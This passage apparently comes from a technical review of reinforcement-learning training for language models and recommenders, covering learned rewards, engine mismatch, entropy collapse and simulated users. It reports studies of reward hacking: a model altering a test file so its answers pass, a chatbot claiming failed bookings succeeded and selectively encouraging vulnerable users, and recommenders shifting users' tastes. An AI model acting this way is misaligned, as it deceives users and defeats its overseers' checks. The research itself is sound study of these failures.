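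Hong and colleagues tested only one KL penalty, 0.001, so their evidence does not fully support their conclusion that reward hacking is a fundamental problem of static reward models rather than a matter of settings. A larger penalty or an earlier stop might have preserved much of the early gain. Cooper scored only half a point higher than the checker alone on each model. Updating made the learned reward safe to use here, but a designer who already has the checker could have done nearly as well without a learned reward.

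### VARL: a discriminator multiplied by a fixed check

A check can be exact and still miss something important. A program may pass its tests after the policy has rewritten every line, when the programmer wanted a small correction. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, proposed VARL, which combines a check with a co-trained discriminator whose demonstrations are human work:

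reward = (1 if the answer passes, otherwise 0) × D

An answer that fails earns nothing, however human it looks. Among answers that pass, those that look more human earn more.

Many of the usual discriminator rewards would work badly as the multiplier in this product. The logit is negative when D is below 0.5, so a correct answer that looked artificial would get a lower reward than a wrong one, and the policy would learn to fail, much as the simulated robots learned to fall over. The multiplier therefore has to be positive. GAIL's usual reward is positive but has no upper limit. It is about ten times as high at D = 0.999 as at D = 0.5, so a few very convincing answers can dominate an update and make the policy gradient noisy. D itself stays between 0 and 1. An upper limit matters more here than in most GRPO training, because the team did not divide advantages by the group's spread.

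VARL was tested on three tasks. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model repaired faulty Python programs. VARL raised the share of correct repairs from 50% to 65%, close to the result of training on the tests alone, while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the tests alone produced wholesale rewrites, even though the prompt forbade them. Training with only the discriminator kept the edits small but did not improve accuracy.

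In the second task, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote stories. Stories have no exact check, so the learned reward was a frozen language model that judged whether each story beat a human one. VARL raised the win rate from 2% to 22% according to a different, stronger judge. Training on the frozen judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but less variety, which the win rate does not measure. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories.

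In the third task, a 3-billion-parameter model had to reach a target number by arithmetic and return its solution together with the test file. The task deliberately let the model alter this file so that any solution passed. Training on the test result alone soon taught the model to cheat. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, with cheating in about 1% of answers. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to recognise altered files.

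Models trained on the test result still cheated more than 96% of the time with KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01, which are too small to prevent cheating. If the reference model cheats once in a thousand answers, cheating every time reduces the reward by only 0.07 at a penalty of 0.01, while passing earns a reward of 1.

The 1% figure may not be stable, however, because a tenth of the demonstrations also contained cheating. Once cheating is rarer in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations, a perfect discriminator should start to treat it as a sign that an output is a demonstration, and reward it. Training lasted only one pass through 15,000 problems, which may not have been long enough for this to happen. Damani and colleagues say that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking and that it depends on demonstrations of good behaviour.

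### What updating costs

Human labels were already a large part of the cost in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Their raters needed only three to five seconds per comparison, too little time to read and check two long chatbot answers. The methods that update the reward model throughout language-model training get their labels in other ways. Cooper needs problems with known answers, and VARL needs thousands of demonstrations. For open-ended requests with neither, new rounds of human comparisons remain the obvious choice, and Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit comes in the first three rounds.

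How much updating a reward model destabilizes training depends on what the model is learning. In Cooper, a correct solution remains correct whatever the policy does, so each update moves the reward model towards the same target. Preferences also provide a fixed target as long as people's tastes don't change. A discriminator's target changes with the policy, because the score it should give an answer depends on how often the policy currently gives that answer.

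VARL's design reflects the difference. Its discriminator trains for 20 steps before the policy starts, and it receives only answers that pass the check. Half of its policy-written examples come from a store covering the whole run. It also stops updating whenever its accuracy on the latest answers reaches 80%, to prevent saturation. When Damani and colleagues gave it full stories instead of summaries, its scores depended largely on length, and the length of the policy's stories fluctuated. The team reports that, even with these precautions, it only reduced the instability.

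Training with preference models can also be unstable. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust exploration on the robot tasks because the reward kept changing, and on Atari they trained the reward model before the policy so that early errors wouldn't lock in bad behaviour. Their runs were less stable than those with the true reward. This could be because the reward changed or because it was learned from only a few hundred comparisons, and they did not separate the two effects.

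## Training collapses that occur without a learned reward

Training can also collapse when the reward is verifiable. These runs serve as a comparison group because a learned reward cannot have caused their collapse.

A fixed reward can still be badly designed. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of 104 billion and one trillion parameters to reason, giving one point for a correct answer and one for correct formatting. One version of the formatting rule required only tags around the reasoning. The model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer, and its reward stopped improving. A stricter rule that required the text to stop right after a closing answer tag fixed this.

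### Two engines, two probabilities

Most teams generate text with an inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang and compute gradients with a separate training engine such as FSDP or Megatron. Both engines load the same parameters, so in exact arithmetic they would give every token the same probability. But computers round, so the result depends on the order of operations. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. The two engines add numbers in different orders, and the small errors pass through many layers. The resulting difference in probabilities is called the training-inference mismatch.

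The policy gradient is correct only if the answers came from the probabilities that the training engine uses. If the training engine gives a token probability p and the inference engine gives it q, the standard correction multiplies that token's gradient by the importance ratio

k = p / q

*LongCat-Next* (2026), on a model for text, images and audio, describes an extreme case from training on questions about images. One token could have a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and as little as 0.01 in the training engine. For the other tokens in the same answer, the average difference was about 0.001. With 0.4 and 0.01, the ratio is

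k = 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025

The inference engine samples this token 40 times as often as the training engine's probability implies, so an uncorrected update gives it 40 times the weight it should have. For an ordinary token with probabilities of 0.400 and 0.401, the ratio between them is 0.998.

The correction reduces the weight of the odd token but not of the text that follows it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a token's ratio corrects only the choice of that token, given the text before it. The later tokens follow from one that should almost never have appeared, yet their own ratios may all be close to 1. This may be why truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios, delayed the LongCat collapse by only a few steps. The cap also leaves a ratio of 0.025 unchanged. Averaging the ratios over the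 answer hides the problem. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 0.025 and the rest have ratios of 1, the geometric mean is 0.996.

As garbled answers entered the training data, the policy became more likely to produce them. The LongCat team stopped this by discarding every answer in which any token's two probabilities differed by more than a set limit, along with answers with unusually high entropy.

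Mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. A rounding error can change the router's choice, so that the two engines use different parts of the model. Yu and colleagues found that the differences stayed small in an ordinary model but had a heavy tail in a mixture-of-experts model. A few very large ratios can then dominate an update. On one trained model, their bound on the gradient's sampling error was more than 20 times as high with the exact correction as with none. They instead cap the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), so with λ = 1 the cap is 1.9 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.1 for one with probability 0.9. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method gave the best average over five mathematics benchmarks.

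### Removing the mismatch

A failing policy might also make the engines disagree, so none of this proves that mismatch causes collapse. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests whether it does with VeXact, an inference engine that uses the same model code as the training engine and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two engines' probabilities agree to the last bit.

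The team trained models on mathematics problems with VeXact and with vLLM, keeping everything else the same. They began with REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient that uses each batch once and has no clipping to mask the effect. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

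GRPO gave a similar result on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GRPO needs each token's probability under the old policy. When the training engine recalculated this probability, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the team instead used the value recorded by vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. With VeXact, the reward held at around 0.93. Tests with other random seeds, a Llama model and a second dataset supported the same conclusion.

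Average measures did not show the start of the failure. With recalculated probabilities, the estimated KL divergence between the new and old policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. Capping the ratios of single tokens and also rejecting answers with a large total mismatch gave results close to VeXact's. But without VeXact for comparison, engineers have to choose the limits largely by trial and error.

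*Ring-Zero* reports success with a mixed ratio that failed in these tests. This ratio divides the training engine's current probability for a token by the one the inference engine recorded. On the 104-billion-parameter model, a baseline using only the inference engine's probabilities collapsed within about 800 steps. Adding IcePop, which ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. Training with the mixed ratio stayed stable. The VeXact team used the same ratio with probabilities recorded by vLLM, and the reward still fell by half, so the ratio alone is unlikely to explain Ring-Zero's stability. Ring-Zero also used a KL penalty, a different clipping rule and 32-bit arithmetic in two sensitive parts of the network.

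### Mismatch that grows during training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that mismatch is an optimisation problem. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards of 0 or 1. Mismatch rose sharply around step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. The gradient had also been growing, although it should shrink as a model fits its training data, so they concluded that noise had come to dominate the updates.

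Their remedy was a smaller learning rate. In their analysis, the progress from one update is roughly proportional to the learning rate, while the damage from noise is proportional to its square, so cutting the rate to a tenth should cut progress to a tenth and damage to a hundredth. At the lower rate, mismatch stayed low and training did not collapse, but early learning was slower.

They therefore started at the full learning rate and looked for a warning sign. In both models they tested, answers grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. Longer answers let more error accumulate. The team's upper bound on the gradient error grows with the square of the length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Their scheduler halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. On the smaller model, answer length surged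 near step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, but 250 only postponed it. They recommend an interval of 1.8 times the step at which the surge occurs, based on these two models.

Both teams found that mismatch and collapse occur together when a fixed check provides the reward, and that capping token ratios can help. The VeXact runs stayed stable without a change to the learning rate, so in that setting the collapse depended on the rounding differences. Zhang and colleagues showed that the same kind of rounding difference can be harmless if the updates are small. A feedback loop would explain both results. Mismatch adds errors to the updates, and the updates move the parameters to where rounding matters more, which increases the mismatch. Either matching the engines or shrinking the updates would break the loop.

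Neither paper tests this directly. Zhang and colleagues had no run without mismatch, and a lower learning rate slows many kinds of failure. The VeXact comparison did not vary the learning rate. The effect of number formats is also unsettled. Earlier researchers found that training was more stable with float16, which rounds more finely than bfloat16, but Zhang and colleagues saw a similar collapse with float16.

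### Entropy collapse

A policy can also stop learning because its output loses variety. Entropy measures that variety:

entropy = − sum of p log p over the possible tokens

If three words have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.90. If the probabilities change to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy falls to 0.11. Entropy collapse usually means a rapid fall in entropy, but *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Baidu, also uses the term for a sharp rise like the one in LongCat-Next.

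Low entropy stops learning because GRPO needs answers that earn different rewards. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of 0-or-1 rewards in a group of g answers, each correct with probability p, as

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

With eight answers per question, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is 0.22 when the probability of a correct answer is p = 0.5, and 0.04 when p = 0.95. At p = 0.95, about 66% of groups have eight identical rewards and give the policy no learning signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes falling entropy and vanishing reward variance as one failure measured in two ways. This is slightly overstated, because varied answers can also earn identical rewards if the question is too easy or too hard.

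Much of the fall in entropy comes from rewarding answers the policy already favours. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy fell most when the policy trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and stayed high when it trained only on those with zero or negative advantage. *UloRL* (2025) narrows the cause to tokens the policy has already mastered, meaning tokens in correct answers that already have a probability above 0.99. When these tokens were excluded from training, entropy rose. Without this mask, it fell in all three models.

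Entropy can fall even if the reward carries no information. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that trains repeatedly on its own samples, all with the same reward. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 0.5, giving an entropy of 0.693. A random update is equally likely to move the first answer's probability to 0.6 or to 0.4. Its average probability is still 0.5, but the entropy is 0.673 either way. The team proved that entropy falls on average under a condition on the shape of the entropy function, and observed this in experiments, even when every answer received −1. GRPO would make no update in this case because it subtracts the average reward, which leaves zero for every answer. Subtracting an average reward also slowed the fall in ordinary training, as the theory would predict, because it reduces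 noise.

The ERNIE team used two masks. With the first, which handles mismatch, entropy collapsed early in training when they kept or dropped whole answers based on their average ratio, but training was stable when they masked single tokens instead. They attribute the collapse to losing many low-entropy answers. LongCat's filter also drops whole answers, but it judges each by its worst token, so a large error can't be averaged away and many small errors don't cause an answer to be dropped. ERNIE's second mask reduces the weight of low-entropy answers to questions the policy already answers reliably, leaving more of the update for harder questions. ERNIE's training may have included learned rewards, but the mismatch mask comparison concerned the policy update, not the reward.

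Without a KL penalty in Ring-Zero, the gap between the engines kept growing, entropy collapsed and the reward crashed. A penalty with a weight of only 0.0001, and a reference model that the team replaced every 400 steps, kept all three under control. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with frozen reward models, by contrast, a KL penalty did no more than early stopping would have. The penalty may help in Ring-Zero because it limits a numerical failure. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) offers a possible link: when a nearly certain model samples an unlikely token, a small gap between the engines becomes a large relative error. Tang and colleagues later narrowed the gap by fine-tuning the original model on short, correct answers from the trained one, and could then train without a KL penalty.

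A strong KL penalty also limits how much the policy can improve. Huang and colleagues proposed a version that constrains only the relative probabilities of correct answers, so the policy can still learn to answer correctly more often. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this version preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary KL penalty and reached higher accuracy.

### Penalties for long reasoning

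Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens for an easy problem, so designers add a reward term that favours short answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point plus a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity, and a wrong answer received a length-dependent penalty of weight β. The table shows results on the MATH-500 benchmark after 1,200 steps.

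| Run | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| β = 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| β = 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| β = 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| β = 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| β = 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Every run with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the two runs that rewarded brevity only in correct answers. Training on correctness without any length term stayed stable, at 88.8% after 1,000 steps, so the length terms must have contributed to the collapses.

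GRPO's normalisation helps explain why even a weight of 0.01 did damage. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong and correctly formatted, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards then cancels the weight β, so weights of 0.01 and 0.10 produce the same advantages. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.9, although Lee and colleagues argue that advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge.

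It is also unclear whether the reward favours longer or shorter wrong answers. The printed reward subtracts β(1 − length/limit) from a wrong answer, which penalises short wrong answers most. The analysis is based on a penalty of β × length, which penalises long ones most. The evidence against penalising wrong answers comes mainly from a wider comparison, in which all eight methods with a continuous penalty collapsed, compared with one of the six other methods.

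The collapsed policy had become worse even by the formula it was supposed to maximise, so this was not ordinary reward hacking. Applying the β = 0 formula to the benchmark averages, with the training limit of 8,192 tokens, gives a reward of about 0.97 before training, 1.03 for the stable run and 0.76 for the collapsed one. Lee and colleagues' remedy rewards brevity only in correct answers, measures it against the recent average length of correct answers, and weakens the bonus when accuracy drops. It kept accuracy at 88.4% with 2,134 tokens.

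### What to log

These records help to distinguish a faulty reward model from a problem in the optimiser or the engines:

1. The training reward, next to a separate measure of quality. If the reward rises while quality falls, as with the frozen reward model in the Cooper experiment, suspect the reward model. If both fall, as in the VeXact comparison, suspect the optimiser or the engines first. With a co-trained reward model, also rescore the same saved answers after each update, because any change in their scores comes from the reward model.
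2. The largest gap between the two engines' probabilities in each batch, and the number of answers containing a gap above a fixed limit. The LongCat team counted answers with at least one gap above 0.4. The mean gap is not enough, because one bad token can spoil an answer. A gap that widens before the reward falls points to a numerical fault.
3. Entropy, separately for correct and incorrect answers. Huang and colleagues found that wrong answers are usually more varied, so total entropy falls as accuracy rises, even if the correct answers stay just as varied. A fall among correct answers is more worrying, but over-optimisation of a learned reward can cause that too.
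4. The share of groups with identical rewards, split into all correct and all wrong. If this share is high while entropy is healthy, the questions are probably too easy or too hard.
5. The size of the gradient and the average answer length. If the gradient grows while the reward stalls, noise may be dominating the updates. A sudden increase in length is a reason to check the engine gap, although a reward model that favours long answers can cause the same increase.
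6. Samples of complete answers, including their endings. Tang and colleagues discovered the formatting exploit by reading the raw text.
7. Regular checkpoints, so that engineers can restart from before the collapse and change one thing at a time. On problems with known answers, they can replace the learned reward with a fixed check. If the collapse remains, they can try matched engines. A lower learning rate is the least informative test, because it can postpone a failure from any of these causes.

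## Dialogue and recommendation tests with logged or simulated users

Designers rarely train dialogue systems and recommenders on real users from the start. In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) call such training too expensive because reinforcement learning needs so many conversations. An untrained recommender also drives users away with its guesses before it has learned what they like. In *Generative Adversarial User Model for Reinforcement Learning Based Recommendation System*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) found that a policy learning from scratch needed about 100,000 interactions to match one that had already been trained on a model of users.

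Logs of past conversations or clicks are the easiest substitute for live users. They record how people reacted to what an earlier system showed them, but not how they would have reacted to anything else. A simulated user can respond to whatever the policy does, but its responses are predictions and may be wrong in the situations that a new policy creates.

### Replies that pass as human

A system that learns to give one reply at a time can be trained on logs alone. In *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) trained a chatbot on film subtitles. The reward was a discriminator's estimate, given the last two utterances, of the probability that a person had written the chatbot's reply.

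A single score for a whole reply doesn't show which word was at fault, so the team used SeqGAN's rollouts to estimate a reward for each word, completing each partial reply five times. A discriminator that scored partial replies directly was much faster but less accurate.

Training was unstable even with these per-word rewards and a pre-trained policy, and the model's perplexity rose sharply after a few hours. Li, Monroe and colleagues attribute this to the policy losing useful feedback. If the policy happens to get worse for a few batches, the discriminator saturates and gives all the policy's replies low scores. These scores don't show what a good reply would be, and the policy has almost no chance of finding one by random sampling.

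To fix this, they also trained the policy on the human reply, as if the policy had written it and earned a reward of 1. The team points out that this update is identical to ordinary maximum-likelihood training. Every adversarial step came with a standard language-modelling step, so the discriminator was never the policy's only source of training signal.

Crowdworkers compared the adversarial chatbot with an earlier system that picks replies by their mutual information with the prompt. They preferred the adversarial chatbot in 62% of single-reply comparisons and the earlier system in 18%, with the rest tied. When each system held three-turn conversations with itself, they preferred the adversarial chatbot's in 72% of comparisons and the earlier system's in 10%. A separate classifier labeled only 10% of the adversarial replies as human, when 50% would mean that it could not tell them from human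 ones. It labeled 37% of replies sampled randomly from the standard model as human, but those replies were often incoherent, so a higher score on this test is weak evidence of a good conversation.

The advantage looked smaller a year later in *Dialogue Generation* (Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2018). Li and colleagues argued that a poor discriminator gives a sparse and unstable reward, which can leave the policy producing nonsense or the same sentence for every prompt. They tested two changes on dialogues from film scripts. The first added an entropy bonus to discourage identical replies. The second kept the bonus and replaced the discriminator with an AIRL-style reward model that scores each word in context. Annotators rated replies from 0 (unusable) to 2.

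| Training | Average rating | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.40 | 69% |
| The 2017 method | 0.39 | 70% |
| With an entropy bonus | 0.53 | 59% |
| With an entropy bonus and the new reward model | 0.54 | 59% |

In these ratings, the 2017 method did no better than maximum likelihood, and nearly all the improvement came with the entropy bonus. In direct comparisons, though, the new reward model beat the bonus alone 36% to 27%. So the results support the concern about repetitive output more strongly than the claim that the reward was poor. The entropy bonus keeps GAIL from imitating an expert exactly, but that seems an acceptable drawback when the alternative is mode collapse. However, agreement between annotators was low, and a non-adversarial model called VHRED scored 0.49.

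A discriminator's mistakes are easy to find in small dialogue models. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025), in *Limitation Learning*, applied GAIL to film dialogue with utterances of at most five tokens, then gave the discriminator random strings. The discriminator rejected most of them but gave a few nonsensical ones a high reward.

### Guided Dialog Policy Learning

Booking a hotel takes several turns, and each user reply depends on what the system has just said, so logs are not enough. Takanobu and colleagues therefore trained their policy against a simulated user. The policy chose dialogue acts, such as informing the user that a restaurant serves Italian food, and other software produced the wording. The demonstrations came from MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,483 conversations in which people play a clerk and a customer arranging things such as hotels, trains and restaurants.

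The usual hand-written reward for such tasks subtracts a point per turn and pays a large sum at the end if the user got everything they wanted. It gives no guidance along the way, and it requires knowing the user's goal. Guided Dialog Policy Learning, or GDPL, instead learns a reward for every turn. The reward has the same form as AIRL's, f(s, a) − log π(a | s), where s summarises the conversation so far and a is the system's act. The reward model f trains alongside the policy to maximise

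average of f over human turns − average of f over the policy's turns

Unlike cross-entropy, this objective has no finite optimum. The score can keep rising for any act that people choose more often than the policy does and keep falling for any act they choose less often.

The team used two simulated users, one that follows an agenda of hand-written rules and one that is a neural network trained on the same conversations. The table shows how often the policy met all the user's requirements and supplied all the requested information.

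| Reward | Rule-based user | Neural user |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, with PPO | 59.1% | 18.3% |
| Discriminator that scores whole conversations (ALDM) | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| GDPL, with all rewards paid at the end | 76.4% | – |
| GDPL, with AIRL's discriminator | 80.5% | – |
| GDPL | 86.5% | 19.7% |

GDPL beats the hand-written reward by 27 points. A version that gives the whole learned reward at the end of the dialogue still beats it by 17, so giving the reward turn by turn accounts for about 10 points. The rest must come from what the learned reward measures.

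The human conversations in MultiWOZ succeeded 75.0% of the time. Some failed because the customer forgot to ask for everything on their list, whereas the rule-based user GDPL was tested with follows its agenda. GDPL's higher success rate therefore doesn't show that it is better than a human clerk.

The last column is more troubling because success fell to 19.7% with the neural user, and ALDM dropped from second place to last. Takanobu and colleagues blame the neural user, which sometimes gives unreasonable responses. If they are right, the choice of simulated user affected the results far more than the choice of reward. Crowdworkers preferred GDPL's conversations to PPO's by 59 to 10 on task success, with 31 draws. They read transcripts of the policy talking to the rule-based user, so this test does not show how the policy would perform with a person.

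### What the adversarial training contributed

In *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?*, Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023) removed the adversarial training to test its effect. They trained the scoring function f only to score human turns highly, froze it, and then trained the policy. The policy learned to keep offering the same restaurant while the simulated user repeated the same request.

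This is the same survival bias as in the robot experiments, because a policy that loops until the 40-turn limit collects more reward than one that books quickly. Adversarial training stops the looping because a loop that becomes common in the policy's conversations soon gets a low score.

GDPL's success rate fell after the tenth of 50 training rounds, as more and more conversations ended with the system announcing that it had nothing to offer. Shimoyama and colleagues call this mode collapse. The decline did not occur when they removed conversations containing that announcement from the demonstrations.

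The failure also depended on a rule in the simulated user, which ends the conversation as soon as it hears that nothing is available. Real people often keep going. In an example from Takanobu and colleagues, a customer who learns that no cheap five-star hotel exists asks for a four-star one instead. If the simulated user had done the same, the announcement would have done less damage. The reward may also have contributed. If most turns had come to earn negative scores, ending the conversation early would have raised the total reward, as falling over did for the simulated robots.

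Shimoyama and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell human turns from random noise, rather than from the policy's output, and used its scores as a fixed reward. They shifted the scores to keep them positive and penalized any exact repetition of a state and act by 30,000 points. With this reward, the policy avoided loops and reached a higher final success rate than GDPL over five random seeds. A designer who knows which exploit to forbid may not need co-training, but this team learned which one to forbid by studying what happened without co-training. It also trained and tested the policy on the same rule-based user.

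### Recommenders trained inside a model of the user

Chen and colleagues learned the user and the reward together. Their model assumes that a person who sees a page of items picks the most rewarding one, with some randomness, or picks nothing. With r(s, a) for the reward of item a to a user with click history s, the probability of a click is

P(a) = exp( r(s, a) ) / sum of exp( r(s, b) ) over every option b

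If two articles have rewards of 2 and 1 and ignoring the page has a reward of 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

In the paper's adversarial formulation, a behaviour model generates clicks, and the reward function acts as the discriminator, trained to score real clicks above generated ones. The paper also proves that, with the entropy term that produces the formula above, this is equivalent to choosing the r that makes the logged clicks most likely. That is ordinary maximum likelihood, so r does not have to be trained against a changing behaviour model. Only other versions of the model need alternating updates, which can be unstable, so the team started training those versions from the maximum-likelihood solution.

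On six datasets, covering films, music, businesses, two shopping sites and news, the model predicted clicks about as well as the best of the established methods. It was clearly better on music, where its top guess was right 24% of the time against 21%, and clearly worse on one shopping site, at 53% against 61%. The logs for three of the datasets did not record what else the user had seen, so the team filled in the rest of each page with similar items.

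The fitted model was then used to train a policy. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose 5 items from 1,000, so the policy picks them one at a time, using a separate network for each position to estimate the long-term reward. This takes about 5,000 evaluations per page.

The team could not run an online test, so it fitted a second user model to 1,000 other readers of the news service and tested the policies on that model. The table gives results for pages of five articles.

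| Policy | Average reward | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Established click predictor (W&D-CCF) | 20.9 | 0.65 |
| Best immediate choice under the user model | 23.0 | 0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward of ±1 for clicks | 25.2 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, learned reward | 25.4 | 0.77 |

Planning ahead helped, but the learned reward was no better here than counting clicks. It had a clearer lead at the paper's other page size, where its click rate was 0.74 against 0.68. Testing on separate readers guards against a policy that has memorised the quirks of its training users, but not against a wrong assumption about users in general, because both user models have the same design and were trained on the same service's logs.

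### Errors in the simulated user

A policy trained inside a user model can exploit two kinds of error. The reward model may overrate some items, as in any system with a learned reward. The simulated user may also behave differently from a real one after certain actions, which the policy can exploit even if every reward is correct.

Suppose a page of honest headlines gets a click 30% of the time and a page of clickbait gets one 50% of the time. Among real readers, 90% stay for another page after honest headlines, but only 60% do after clickbait. The logs contain few clickbait pages, so the simulated user stays 90% of the time after either kind of page. The expected number of clicks in a visit is the click rate divided by the share of readers who leave after each page.

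| Policy | Clicks per visit, simulated | Clicks per visit, real |
|---|---|---|
| Honest headlines | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Clickbait | 5.0 | 1.25 |

The policy learns to serve clickbait even though the simulated user predicts every click rate perfectly. A test on the same simulated user shows an improvement of two thirds, but clicks from real readers would fall by more than half. A second model fitted to the same logs would probably share the error, because it would lack the same data.

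Bai, Guan and Wang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Training for Online Recommendation*, used a discriminator to limit this kind of damage. Their method, IRecGAN, fits a user model to the logs and lets it interact with the recommender. The discriminator compares the simulated sessions with logged ones, and its verdict D trains the user model to be more realistic. It also scales the recommender's reward, which for each simulated step is

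D × (1 + 3r)

where r is 1 for a purchase and 0 otherwise. If a session is nine times as common in simulation as in the logs, a perfect discriminator gives it a D of 0.1. A purchase in that session then earns 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a step without a purchase in a session that is equally common in both.

In the clickbait example, the discriminator would classify long visits full of clickbait as fake, and they would lose most of their reward. But a session can be missing from the logs because no real user would behave that way or because the old recommender never offered those items. The discriminator can't distinguish these cases, so it also lowers the reward for good new recommendations. Skill discovery has the same ambiguity when a classifier gives an unfamiliar state a low score.

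Bai and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 10 user states and 50 items. They trained policies on logs from this environment and then ran them in the environment itself, so the test could expose a policy that had merely exploited the learned user model. IRecGAN earned the highest average reward in every setting except the one with the largest set of logs from a recommender that chose items at random, where the adversarially trained user model did better on its own.

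The results on real data are less clear. The team had each method reorder the items that users had seen in shopping sessions from the CIKM Cup 2016 competition, then checked whether the clicked items came first. IRecGAN was the most precise over the top ten places. For the top place alone, its precision was 6.8%, compared with 6.4% for the same design without a discriminator, a difference within the margin of error. A plain model of user clicks reached 8.2%. Reordering old pages is also a weak test of long-term reward, which was the reason for using reinforcement learning.

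### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot would learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with simulated users supplying the reward as well as the conversation. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and in most of the experiments a second copy of it played the user. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, the simulated users rated the conversations, and the researchers updated the chatbot with KTO, an algorithm that learns from single answers labelled good or bad.

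The team designed four situations in which a harmful answer could earn a good rating:

- A user tempted by drugs, theft or violence wants encouragement.
- A user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful and may enjoy it in the short term.
- A user with strong political views wants agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four. The booking assistant, for example, learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

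In the first situation, the team also varied how many users would reward encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged them while giving everyone else sound advice. If sound advice pleases 98% of users and encouragement pleases the other 2%, telling the groups apart raises the approval rate to 100%, from 98% for always giving sound advice, so a company watching the average would see a slight improvement.

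Attempts to prevent this only partly worked. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but it also taught the booking assistant the subtler tactic of talking users out of wanting a booking instead of lying about one. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change.

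Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and wrote the vulnerabilities into them. Their results show what a chatbot learns if some people reward harmful answers, but they didn't measure how many people do. They argue that a small minority would be enough for a chatbot to learn harmful behavior. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real annotators about factual and coding questions.

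This failure differs from the clickbait one because the simulated user may be accurate. If some people do reward encouragement, the problem is using approval as the reward, and a more realistic simulated user would teach the chatbot to manipulate real people more effectively.

Longer conversations might give a chatbot more chances to manipulate users. But when the team trained on conversations of up to ten turns, the process was so unstable that harmful behaviour increased no more than it had with one or two turns.

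### Changing what users want

A recommender can raise its reward by changing its users' tastes. Chen and colleagues built such changes into their user model by making the reward for an item depend on earlier clicks. In their example, a listener who happens to hear a Taylor Swift song may come to like her other songs, or tire of them after hearing too many. They consider a policy's ability to plan for these changes an advantage.

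Suppose a reader values a page of news at 2 and a page of gossip at 1, but after ten pages of gossip comes to value gossip at 3. Over 100 pages, news earns 200 and gossip earns 10 × 1 + 90 × 3 = 280, so a policy that plans ahead will serve gossip. By the reader's original tastes, the gossip was worth only 100. The policy's reward is the same whether it has helped the reader discover an interest or replaced one that was harder to satisfy.

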